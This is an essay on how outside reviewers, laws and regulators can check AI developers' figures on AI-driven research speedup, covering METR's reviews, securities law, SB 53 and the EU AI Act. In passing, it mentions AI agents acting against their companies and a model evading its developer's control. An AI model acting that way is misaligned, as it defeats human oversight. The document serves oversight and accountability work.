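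Anthropic has given up some of its control over the publication of outside reviews during 2026. When METR reviewed the February risk report, the two had a mutual nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information. METR disclosed that Anthropic also had a general right to veto the review, which METR hoped to drop from future arrangements. Anthropic removed nothing and did not use the veto. METR was free throughout to tell people that the review was under way, so a veto would have been conspicuous.

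The February review was also useful despite its restrictive terms. METR found significant problems with the report's reasoning, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements in March, and published its review in May. Anthropic was expected to correct its account of the staff survey, so METR published two versions of the review, one of the original report and one that accounted for the expected corrections. METR (2026) promised a further update if the corrected report changed METR's opinion. It also recommended that Anthropic track earlier signs of acceleration, such as how efficiently its algorithms use computing power.

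In November Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing, and METR says it could also publish its highest-level conclusions freely. Readers still saw less of the evidence than in May, because this time Anthropic used its right to redact. The redactions affected METR's review of the August report less than the main assessment, and METR described all the redactions that were important to its conclusions in that review.

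Anthropic has since agreed to different terms for a separate group of six METR researchers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up the right to block what they publish and can ask them to remove only narrow categories of material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can explain the nature of each removal and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

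These researchers have the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, make narrow checks and need Anthropic's permission to publish. OpenAI has promised to bring in outside evaluators in a similar way.

The new terms might not have protected the evidence Anthropic removed in November. A chart showing which training method produced most of a year's gain is not customer data or legal advice, but Anthropic might call it a detail of architecture. If Anthropic could not, the six researchers could publish the kind of explanation that McCandlish thinks would help rivals go faster, though they could choose to withhold it.

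## What does the law do about a misleading figure?

METR can publish a finding that a developer's figure is misleading, but it can't fine the developer or make it compensate anyone. Courts and regulators can, under two kinds of law. Securities law protects people who buy and sell shares, who mostly lose money when a company looks better than it is. The newer laws on advanced AI protect the public from disasters, so they matter more when a developer makes its models look less dangerous than they are.

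### False claims to investors

The main American rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. An investor who sues under it must prove that the company made a false statement, or made a statement misleading by leaving something out. The misstated or omitted fact must be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. The investor must also prove that the company knew it was misleading people or was reckless about it, and that he relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The SEC can also sue, and it doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money.

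Courts dismiss legal claims over vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, because they assume that no reasonable investor relies on it. Anthropic's statement that using Claude internally was strengthening its "leadership position" is close to puffery. Its statement that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026 is a factual claim, because someone could check it against the company's records. But Anthropic didn't define a contribution, so an investor who sued would first have to establish what the company had counted.

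A staff estimate of uplift is an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still be misleading if the company leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to know. If a company told investors about a 12x uplift without mentioning that the figure came from an emoji poll on Slack, an investor could argue that the omission was misleading even if every employee had answered honestly.

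### Stricter rules for a prospectus

Buyers in a public offering have a much easier case under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. They only have to show that the registration statement contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission, not that the company meant to deceive anyone. The company's directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by proving that they were careful, but the company can't.

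Damages could be very large. Investors bought about 980 million shares in Anthropic's offering, including those the founders sold. If a court found that a speedup figure was false and that the truth coming out had lowered the share price by $5, the buyers' losses would be about $4.9 billion. A company can reduce the damages by showing that something else made the price fall, and most such cases settle for a small fraction of the claimed losses.

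Many buyers may not be able to sue under Section 11. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court confirmed that plaintiffs must show they own shares registered under the misleading document. Anthropic let employees sell some of their existing shares from the first day of trading. If a different registration, or none, covered those shares, people who bought on the open market would struggle to prove which kind they had. People who bought directly in the offering would not have this problem.

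American law also protects companies that make forecasts. Under a 1995 statute, investors generally can't sue over a forecast if the company labelled it as one and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Congress excluded initial public offerings, because investors know little about a company that has never published regular accounts. The protection therefore didn't cover Anthropic's statement that it expected to get "substantially more leverage from Claude". Specific warnings can still help in such offerings, because courts had begun dismissing suits over carefully qualified forecasts before 1995. Now that Anthropic is listed, it can use the protection for its next forecast of how much AI will speed up its research.

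The law is therefore strictest about a company's figures when the company has the most reason to inflate them. But Section 11 doesn't cover Anthropic's June essay, which wasn't part of the registration statement. An investor who sued over the essay would have to prove recklessness or intent.

### The cases so far

The SEC has punished companies for exaggerating their use of AI, known as AI washing, but the companies have been small and the claims crude. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. They paid a combined $400,000, according to Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026).

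A January 2025 case is closer to a developer's claim about how much work AI does. Presto Automation had claimed that its voice system for taking drive-through restaurant orders removed the need for human order-takers. The SEC found that most orders needed human help, but it did not fine the company.

*Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (Legal 500, 2026) reports that the SEC brought no cases about AI claims in the first half of 2026 and three in August and September. Two of them concerned alleged confidence scams in which the trading platform or trading bots did not exist. The third was against GenesisAI, a start-up that had raised more than $5.3 million, according to *SEC, AI Startup Settle Action Over $5.3M Offering* (Perera, 2026). The SEC alleged that the company's customer waiting list did not exist and that its valuations rested on subjective estimates.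 Its former chief executive agreed to give up $50,000, with interest, and to pay a $50,000 penalty. The SEC obtained $343 million in civil penalties across all its cases that fiscal year, according to its annual results (SEC, 2026).

No regulator appears to have brought a case over a developer's claim about research speed, but the SEC's interest in AI companies has grown. On 30 October its enforcement director, David Woodcock, said that the agency was monitoring their disclosures and that where these fell short, "then enforcement will be present". Investors at the time worried mostly about spending and circular deals, in which a supplier invests in its own customer. But National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026) also advised companies to test their claims about productivity gains against data.

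Private investors have been more active than the SEC. Class actions over AI claims more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, according to the American Bar Association's *AI Washing* (2026). In a class action filed in June 2025, investors accuse the medical data company Tempus AI of overstating its AI capabilities and the value of its contracts. The suit relies on Rule 10b-5, and a suit over an inflated speedup probably would too.

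The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also gives customers some protection by policing deceptive advertising. It started more than a dozen AI-washing cases in 2025. Many of the latest cases involve claims made to businesses, according to Mondaq's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026), and the FTC expects advertisers to have evidence for their claims, whether the buyer is a consumer or a company. If a developer advertised a coding agent by citing its own engineers' output, the FTC could ask for the developer's evidence.

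### When a low figure harms investors

Securities law can also punish a company for hiding good news. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company repeatedly denied that it was discussing a merger. Shareholders who sold before the merger announcement sued because they had sold too cheaply, and the Supreme Court let the case continue. If a developer understated a speedup that would have raised its share price, people who sold in the meantime could make the same argument under Rule 10b-5. Section 11 would not help them because it protects only buyers.

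Investors could lose money if a company understated its speedup and the understatement hid a danger. Suppose a company said in its prospectus that it was far from its research-automation threshold, then announced a month later that it had crossed it and was stopping work. The shares would probably fall, and buyers could claim that the prospectus had misled them. Anthropic avoided most of this risk by disclosing that it had crossed its threshold in an amendment to its prospectus before it sold any shares to the public. Securities law can discourage understatement, but only when somebody who traded the shares loses money.

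### California

California was the first state to regulate what developers say about catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, prohibits them from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their most powerful models or about how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and they may not mislead anyone about whether they follow it.

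The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or
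- evade the control of its developer or user.

Research automation is not on the list. A prosecutor could argue that by understating its speedup, a developer also understates the risk of a model escaping its control, because faster progress leaves less time for safety work. That argument would take many steps to prove in court, and the developer could reply that it had only described how productive its staff were.

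California law bars developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. A developer arguably does this if it claims to be below a research-automation threshold in its framework when its own evidence shows otherwise. But each developer decides what its framework contains. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the California law and continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If the threshold appears only in the voluntary policy, a misleading claim about it might not break the law.

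A developer also has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. It needs both, so a sincere but careless estimate would not qualify. Anthropic's August claim of "less than a factor of 2" would be hard to attack under this test, because its central estimate was below two. A developer that privately estimated 1.9x would be at more legal risk if it told the public that its speedup was "modest", and could hardly claim good faith if it published 1.2x.

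Only California's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue averaged about that much every twelve minutes in the first nine months of 2026. An earlier version of the bill set a maximum of $10 million and had no good-faith exception, according to a State Assembly analysis.

The law may even make admitting a large speedup slightly more expensive. A developer now faces a penalty for breaking its own framework, so crossing a threshold creates a legal duty to do what the framework promises. But the penalty is capped at the same $1 million, which is tiny compared with the cost of halting development.

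The rules on redaction are more useful. Developers may redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows and keep the unredacted version for five years. If a dispute reached court, a prosecutor could compare what the developer published with what it knew.

One commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that the ban would push companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, since saying nothing is safer than making a statement a court might find misleading. Large developers must still summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. But the law does not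 require a speedup figure in either summary, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise leaving it out or making it vague.

### New York and Illinois

Two other states have adopted versions of the California rules with the same definition of catastrophic risk and good-faith exception, so a low estimate of research speed would raise the same doubts there.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026. New York's Attorney General will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The final amendment lowered these limits from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act also creates an office with rulemaking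 power in the state's financial regulator. That office might ask developers for more detail about research automation, but the act doesn't require it to.

The governor of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. The law takes effect on the same day as New York's, according to DLA Piper (2026), and has the same penalties. It is the only one of the three laws to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year, let it see unredacted versions of their published documents, and publish its report with redactions.

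The section of the law that the auditor has to check also bans misleading statements, so the auditor would apparently have to consider whether the developer's claims about its framework were misleading. Those could include a claim to be below a research-automation threshold, if the framework has one. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois approach to securities law, because the state requires disclosure and leaves others to judge what companies disclose. But Illinois provides no standard for measuring research speed.

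### The European Union

The EU's rules cover research automation more directly. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting that duty, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories must assess the risk of people losing control of a model. The Code gives models that improve AI systems by themselves as one way this could happen, and lists automating AI research among the capabilities to consider.

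Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their annual worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more. It can fine them for breaking their duties or for giving it misleading information in reply to a formal request, whether on purpose or through negligence. The limit on a 2027 fine against Anthropic would depend on the company's 2026 revenue. Three per cent of its revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone is about $1 billion, a thousand times California's limit for one violation.

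A developer that seriously understated research automation to the Commission could therefore face a penalty. But the Code sets no threshold or method of measurement, and the developer could defend a low figure by pointing to reasonable choices in its calculation. Most of what developers send the Commission is confidential, so the public may see only what developers choose to publish.

### Voluntary promises and older laws

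In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can sue a company for breaking the accord itself, and it contains no known rule on figures for how much AI speeds up research.

Breaking a public promise can still be illegal under ordinary consumer law if the promise deceived people. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, used this approach on 16 November 2026 when he sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. He alleged that the company had "misled and endangered the public" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). His main grounds were public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face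 hack*). He called OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and asked the court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major developer had identified. The court has not ruled, and the case is about security, not research speed. If Bonta wins, other states could use similar laws against a developer that published reassuring safety claims it knew were wrong. The $1 million limit in SB 53 would not apply in those cases, and the developer's own internal estimates would be the best evidence against it.

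### Staff who think a figure is wrong

Those estimates would probably become known through an employee. SB 53 protects staff responsible for dealing with the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people in the company. Large developers must also let these staff report anonymously within the company and update them monthly on the investigation.

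To report a danger, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that it is specific and substantial and results from a catastrophic risk. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that this standard is too hard to meet. An employee who thinks a reported speedup of 1.3x should have been 2x would struggle to meet it. It would be easier to report that the company had made a misleading statement about its framework. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counts the ability to report such statements among the law's successes. Employees outside safety roles can also report violations under California's general whistleblower law.

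These rules leave out some of the people best placed to notice a wrong figure. The California Legislature removed contractors from the new protections, and METR's researchers inside Anthropic are not Anthropic employees. Illinois has protections similar to California's. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so staff there must rely on the state's general law.

Someone who tells the SEC that a figure is inflated may also earn money. The agency pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. None of the three state laws offers a reward for exposing an understated risk.

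### Which error costs more

The table compares the main laws as they apply to a research-speed figure.

| Law | Who can act | Maximum cost | Does it cover research speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11 (prospectus) | Buyers of the shares | Their losses, up to the offer price | Yes, if the figure matters to investors |
| Rule 10b-5 | Investors and the SEC | Investors' losses, plus penalties | Yes, if the figure matters to investors |
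| California SB 53 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Only through catastrophic risk or the developer's framework |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | As in California |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, as a source of systemic risk |

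American law deters overstatement more than understatement. Thousands of investors can sue over an inflated figure, and if it appeared in a prospectus, they don't have to prove intent. Only a few state officials can act on a low figure given to the public, and they would first have to show that the law covers it. Even a developer certain of being caught would find a $1 million fine far cheaper than new safeguards.

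The difference is smaller in practice than on paper. The SEC's penalties for AI washing so far would be trivial for a company worth a trillion dollars, and investors can recover money only if they can connect a false figure to a fall in the share price, which would be hard for a figure like code per engineer. The EU's fines could change the balance for developers that operate there, but the Commission has been able to impose them for only a few months.

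Neither a prosecutor nor an investor could easily prove that an estimate was false. Even METR's estimate ranged from 1.3x to 3x, so a court could hardly find that a company's 1.7x was wrong. They would have a stronger case if they could show that the company had told the public one thing while its own staff had concluded another. Vague claims are the safest for a company under both kinds of law. "Significantly faster" is close to puffery in an investor's lawsuit, and a prosecutor would have difficulty proving it false. A company that published a best estimate and explained its method would give its opponents more to test in court.

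## What would make an outside check effective?

A court can compare what a developer told the public with what its staff believed, but it can't work out how fast the research is going. That requires access to the developer's evidence and a way of judging it that favours neither a high answer nor a low one.

Reviewers can easily question estimates in one direction more than the other. Someone worried about runaway AI will question a low figure harder than a high one, and a fund manager deciding whether to buy shares may do the opposite. Anthropic's check was one-sided because it went back only to the staff whose survey answers implied more risk. A reviewer can avoid this by checking high and low answers equally, for example by rechecking the most reassuring answers as well as the most alarming ones.

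Reviewers are also more effective when they judge a figure separately from the argument for it. In reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR considered whether the company had given enough information, whether its reasoning held up, and whether METR agreed with the conclusion. This let METR agree that the risk was very low while recording significant problems with the argument. If METR could only have passed or failed the report, it would have had to pass it, and Anthropic would have had less reason to improve its method.

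### Definitions fixed before anyone sees the data

METR got speedups from 1.1x to 2.9x from the same benchmark scores, depending on its assumptions. A developer that sees all its results before choosing a method can pick the result it likes. Suppose the true speedup is 1.8x and the developer has five defensible methods, each typically off by about 0.2 in either direction. If the errors are independent, it will publish about 2.03x on average if it always reports the highest result, and about 1.57x if it always reports the lowest. It could therefore land on either side of a 2x threshold without making a calculation error.

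Leading medical journals require researchers to register a trial's main outcome before the first patient enrolls, so that they can't measure twenty outcomes and report only the one that improved. A developer could likewise submit its measurement method to a reviewer before it finishes training a model. The method would specify the quantity the developer will report, the baseline, the benchmarks and models it will count, and the formula for converting staff productivity into overall progress.

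Registering a definition of the speedup in advance takes little effort, but a developer could get round it by choosing something vague, such as "substantially faster", or by revising the definition later. Some revisions are necessary, because models become too capable for existing tests. When statistical agencies change how they measure prices, they often publish the old and new series side by side for a while. If a developer published results from both its old and new methods for one generation of models, readers could see how much of a change in its figure came from the new method.

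Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks people have begun talking about audits too soon. She points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She was writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which is harder to measure than a speedup, but her objection applies here too, because nobody can audit "4x" until the developer has said which quantity has quadrupled.

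### One figure for every reader

Even with a fixed definition, a developer can give customers one measure of speedup and safety reviewers another. A rule like one in American accounting could prevent this. US companies often publish "adjusted" profits that leave out costs they consider unusual. Since 2003, the SEC has required companies that do this to also give the nearest figure under normal accounting rules and show how to get from one to the other.

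An AI developer could follow the same rule. Whenever it wrote in an advertisement, prospectus or system card that its staff were four times as productive, it would add its estimate of overall progress and explain how it got from one figure to the other. Customers and safety reviewers would then both see, for example, 4x for staff productivity and 1.6x for overall progress.

Developers could most easily get around this rule by no longer publishing numbers, because a claim like "significantly faster" gives a checker nothing to reconcile. The rule would therefore work best alongside a duty to publish at regular intervals. In its September post on research acceleration, OpenAI wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants regulators to make developers publish this progress,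 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He also wants safety frameworks to become widely mandatory and to be enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. OpenAI would lose less under a requirement than by disclosing alone, because its rivals would have to disclose too.

A report by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also recommends that AI developers share information about trends in research automation and that Congress legislate for more openness about how companies manage the risks. It recommends protection for whistleblowers too.

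Toner and colleagues, reporting on an expert workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), were more hesitant. They accept that companies may share information selectively to attract investment, which is an argument for making disclosure compulsory. But some participants who had worked in government praised companies' existing willingness to share information informally. A strict legal duty could give company lawyers more say over what to share, and could lock in measures that soon go out of date. One option they give is two tiers of reporting, with detailed reports to the government and more general ones to the public. The law could also require companies to publish but leave the list of measures to guidance that a regulator can update.

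### Surveys that somebody else runs

In the Redwood Research post where he questioned Anthropic's 4x figure, Greenblatt proposed that a third party survey or interview employees, managers and leaders in a standard way across AI companies. He also wanted each developer to state its own view and those of key individuals, such as Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. If staff reported 4x in the poll and Kaplan estimated 1.5x, readers would know how seriously to take the poll.

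METR advised Anthropic to word the survey questions neutrally, instead of presenting the survey as a way to rule out a danger, and to add an answer such as "very unlikely", meaning a chance below 1%, or let people enter any percentage. It also recommended surveying more people and reporting what access they had to the model and for how long. A larger sample would make a reassuring result much stronger. If 130 randomly chosen people all said no, as many as about one in 43 of the whole staff might still say yes, compared with about one in six if only 16 people were asked and all said no.

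Greenblatt cares less about sample size, and would rather hear from employees who understand exactly what each definition of uplift means than from an unbiased sample. These employees are less likely to answer from a general impression, but whoever chooses them could bias the result, and they may all have learned the same theory from one another. A surveyor could ask both groups and publish both results. If the informed employees said 1.5x and everyone else said 4x, the higher figure would probably reflect a general impression.

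An outside surveyor can also keep answers anonymous to the developer by holding the names and sharing only totals. Staff would then have less reason to give the answer the company wanted, and the surveyor could still follow up with a random selection of people who gave high and low answers. A developer could still influence the result by choosing whom to invite, briefing staff beforehand, or asking for totals from teams so small that a manager could guess who said what. The surveyor should therefore draw the sample from a full staff list and refuse to report on very small groups. A half-hour survey of 130 people would take only 65 hours of staff time.

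Anonymity doesn't prevent honest mistakes, which were also common in METR's survey of technical workers. Repeating that survey could help. METR reports that the median respondent put the value of their work with AI at 2x in March 2026 and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. Asking the same people again in March 2027 would show whether their forecasts matched their later estimates, but checking whether those estimates were correct would take other evidence.

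### Internal records

Anthropic gave METR much of that evidence for its November assessment. According to Mowshowitz, the material included Anthropic's history of model training efficiency, spending on agents over time, records of which staff were responsible for which advances, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own.

Toner and colleagues proposed several indicators that a reviewer could draw from such records. They thought measurements of research progress and researchers' own impressions were especially valuable and could feasibly be collected now. METR also recommended that Anthropic track its algorithmic efficiency and its spending on different research inputs. The table shows how some of the indicators would look if the speedup were large, and what else could produce the same result.

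| Record | Sign of a large speedup | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed training result | It falls faster than before | People had unusually good ideas |
| Research spending on staff, agents and chips | Agents take a growing share | The company uses its own product freely because it pays less than customers do |
| Computing power for experiments that AI designed | It grows compared with experiments that people designed | Staff changed how they label experiments |
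| Improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship | They become common | Researchers became more generous with credit |
| Time between internal use and public release of a model | It gets longer, because the model is worth more inside the company | Safety work delayed the release |
| Hiring | The company hires fewer junior engineers | Budgets changed |

The first indicator comes closest to measuring research progress directly. Suppose that reaching a certain training result took 900 units of computing power two years ago, 300 a year ago and 50 now. Efficiency rose threefold in the first year and sixfold in the second. Because these gains multiply, the pace of progress rose by a factor of ln 6 / ln 3, or about 1.6. Doubling the pace would have required a ninefold gain in the second year. The measure leaves out later stages of training, so a reviewer would also need benchmark scores.

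Records are harder to slant than survey answers because staff mostly create them for other purposes. But a developer chooses which records to hand over, so the reviewer should choose some of them. For example, the reviewer could pick fifty changes to the training code at random and interview the people responsible for each.

Reviewers also need records for every model, including unreleased ones. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power going to experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Increases for other models offset about 85% of that drop. OpenAI restricted the work for safety and published the figures itself, but they show how quickly researchers can shift their work away from the one model that outsiders are watching.

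Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI would test the surveys better than any record, but this is getting harder to do. In METR's second trial, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so METR (2026) considered its estimate of the speedup a likely lower bound. An AI company that wanted a small figure could hold back the same tasks on purpose. A reviewer could prevent this by drawing tasks from the team's existing list before anyone knew which ones they would have to do without AI. Even a few dozen tasks would show roughly how far staff overestimate the speedup, though some researchers would work more slowly for a while.

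### Who controls publication

Even reviewers with full access can't correct what the public believes if they can't publish their findings. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Prompt publication could expose an inflated figure before investors buy shares, or a deflated one before the next model is put into use without adequate safeguards.

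METR has already tried an arrangement that could work for checking claims about research speed. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a study of whether AI agents inside the companies might act against them. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR says the companies "had no editorial control". METR also says that, except where noted, no company removed anything else important to its conclusions. Because the study included four companies, any company that refused to take part would have stood out.

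It is harder to stop a developer from withholding evidence than from withholding conclusions. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an evaluator complains that reviewers have to justify in advance why they should be allowed to share each piece of information. Developers could instead have to explain each removal. Anthropic's terms for METR's embedded team go some way towards this by letting reviewers publicly challenge its redactions.

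Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September. A team that works inside a company all year can notice when an internal estimate changes between one published report and the next, which an eleven-week visit might miss. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires them to be experts who hold no shares in the company, so they should have no financial interest in a high share price. But they still depend on the company's goodwill, and a developer that wanted to mislead them could keep its frankest discussions out of writing.

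Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He compared METR's team with the resident examiners at large banks, who have far more staff and decades of practice. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with what they receive. But six may be enough to check one figure if that is their job. METR needed fewer than three people to assess Anthropic's speed.

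Reuters also reported concerns that the companies choose their own reviewers. A government body could choose the reviewers or do the reviews itself. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that works with developers on testing, at least $84 million a year for all of its work. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every 17 hours in the first nine months of 2026. A government reviewer might face political pressure that a nonprofit does not, so it would be safer to have both.

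### A review from start to finish

Suppose a developer tells customers its staff are 4x as productive with AI, and reports in its system card that it is "below threshold", where the threshold is a doubling of overall progress due to AI. A reviewer could ask for seven things, in this order.

| | Request | What the answer would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The exact question behind the 4x, who answered it and when | Whether 4x describes speed on present tasks or serial labour acceleration |
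| 2 | Every version of the threshold and the method for judging it, with dates | Whether the developer changed the rules after seeing its results |
| 3 | The individual survey answers, without names | Whether a few people or one team produced the 4x |
| 4 | The formula that converts productivity into overall progress | Whether "below threshold" depends on one uncertain assumption |
| 5 | Benchmark scores and training efficiency for all models, including unreleased ones | How fast the models are actually improving |
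| 6 | Records of hiring, computing power and the source of the main advances | How much of the change AI could have caused |
| 7 | The developer's own dated estimates and forecasts, including those it gave its board and investors | Whether it told the public what it believed |

An effective outside check would start with definitions, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the later answers. The reviewer would see the developer's private estimates last, after writing down their own, to keep the reviewer's estimate independent.

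As an invented example, suppose the reviewer learns that the 4x came from asking staff how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. The figure therefore measures current work acceleration, and the individual answers show no sign that only a few people's answers account for it. The reviewer then surveys staff on how many times faster everyone would have to work to make up for losing AI, and the median is 2x. Greenblatt's formula converts this to overall progress of about 1.3x, or between 1.15x and 1.4x for the range of exponents he finds plausible. If the 4x had been serial labour acceleration, the range would have been 1.3x to 2.1x, and the reviewer could not have used the formula to determine whether the developer was below its threshold.

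According to the records, benchmark scores are rising 1.7 times as fast as in the baseline period, and training efficiency about 1.6 times as fast. Both are higher than the 1.3x estimated from the survey, so either something besides AI has sped up progress or staff underestimate how much AI helps. The research staff has grown by half, and two people had the idea behind the year's largest advance before they used agents much. The reviewer concludes that AI alone has made progress between 1.3 and 1.7 times as fast, so "below threshold" is right for today's models. The 4x is misleading without its definition, because customers could think they would get four times as much out of their staff.

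Finally, the reviewer reads a forecast from the month before the system card, in which the developer expected AI to make progress 2.2 times as fast once its next model was in use. If the developer's threshold covers only observed progress, the card was accurate but left out the forecast, which a safety reader most needed to know. If the threshold also covers expected progress, as Anthropic's does, the card was wrong. The review has then found one figure that was too flattering and another that was too reassuring.

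The developer might refuse some of these requests. If it withheld the scores of unreleased models, the reviewer could still publish the rest and state that nobody outside the company had checked how fast its newest models were improving.

### Secrets, security and cost

Secrecy is a weak reason for developers to withhold a best estimate of the speedup and its range. Their most serious objection is that a detailed review would help their rivals, but Anthropic let METR publish how large the speedup was while hiding what caused it.

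Secrecy is a better reason to withhold the evidence, and no arrangement fully solves that problem. Two-tier disclosure would at least let officials check the reviewer's reasoning. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should want to see METR's full report. Another possibility is to publish the evidence after a year or so. Leading developers are often only months apart, so by then a training method would have lost much of its value to close rivals, though it could still help a less careful developer further behind.

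Every extra person with access to a developer's research might leak it or be hacked. Reviewers of research speed can reduce this risk because they don't need a copy of the model. METR reached its estimate without using Anthropic's unreleased models, and a reviewer can work on the company's own machines and take away only totals.

An outside check takes little work for companies of this size. METR's side took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. The developer may give up more, because METR needed a lot of time from the two Anthropic researchers it believed knew most about measuring the speedup, which took them away from other work. Reviewing four developers every quarter would take METR about nine person-years of work a year, so finding enough qualified people may be harder than paying them.

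### Figures that people learn to game

A measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it, which economists call Goodhart's law. If a regulator required stronger safeguards whenever AI wrote 95% of a developer's code, the developer could have staff write more of it by hand. If investors rewarded a high percentage, the developer could have agents write code that nobody needed.

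A reviewer can make misreporting harder by using several measures that a developer can't easily manipulate at the same time. Padding the codebase raises code per engineer but doesn't reduce the computing power needed to train a model. Holding back a model's benchmark scores makes progress look slower, but the developer's spending on agents and its own forecasts would still show what it expected. Reviewers could also choose some samples without notice. A determined developer might still deceive them, but it would have to falsify records that many of its staff use every day.

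Outsiders can also test released models without a developer's permission, as Epoch AI does. IFP notes that as of August 2026 Epoch AI's results showed no recent speedup, while Anthropic's own index showed a faster trend since Mythos. Epoch AI can't test unreleased models, and the two indexes use different benchmarks. A reviewer with access to both sets of scores could find out how much each difference contributes to the disagreement, for instance by removing unreleased models from Anthropic's index and scoring the rest on Epoch AI's benchmarks.
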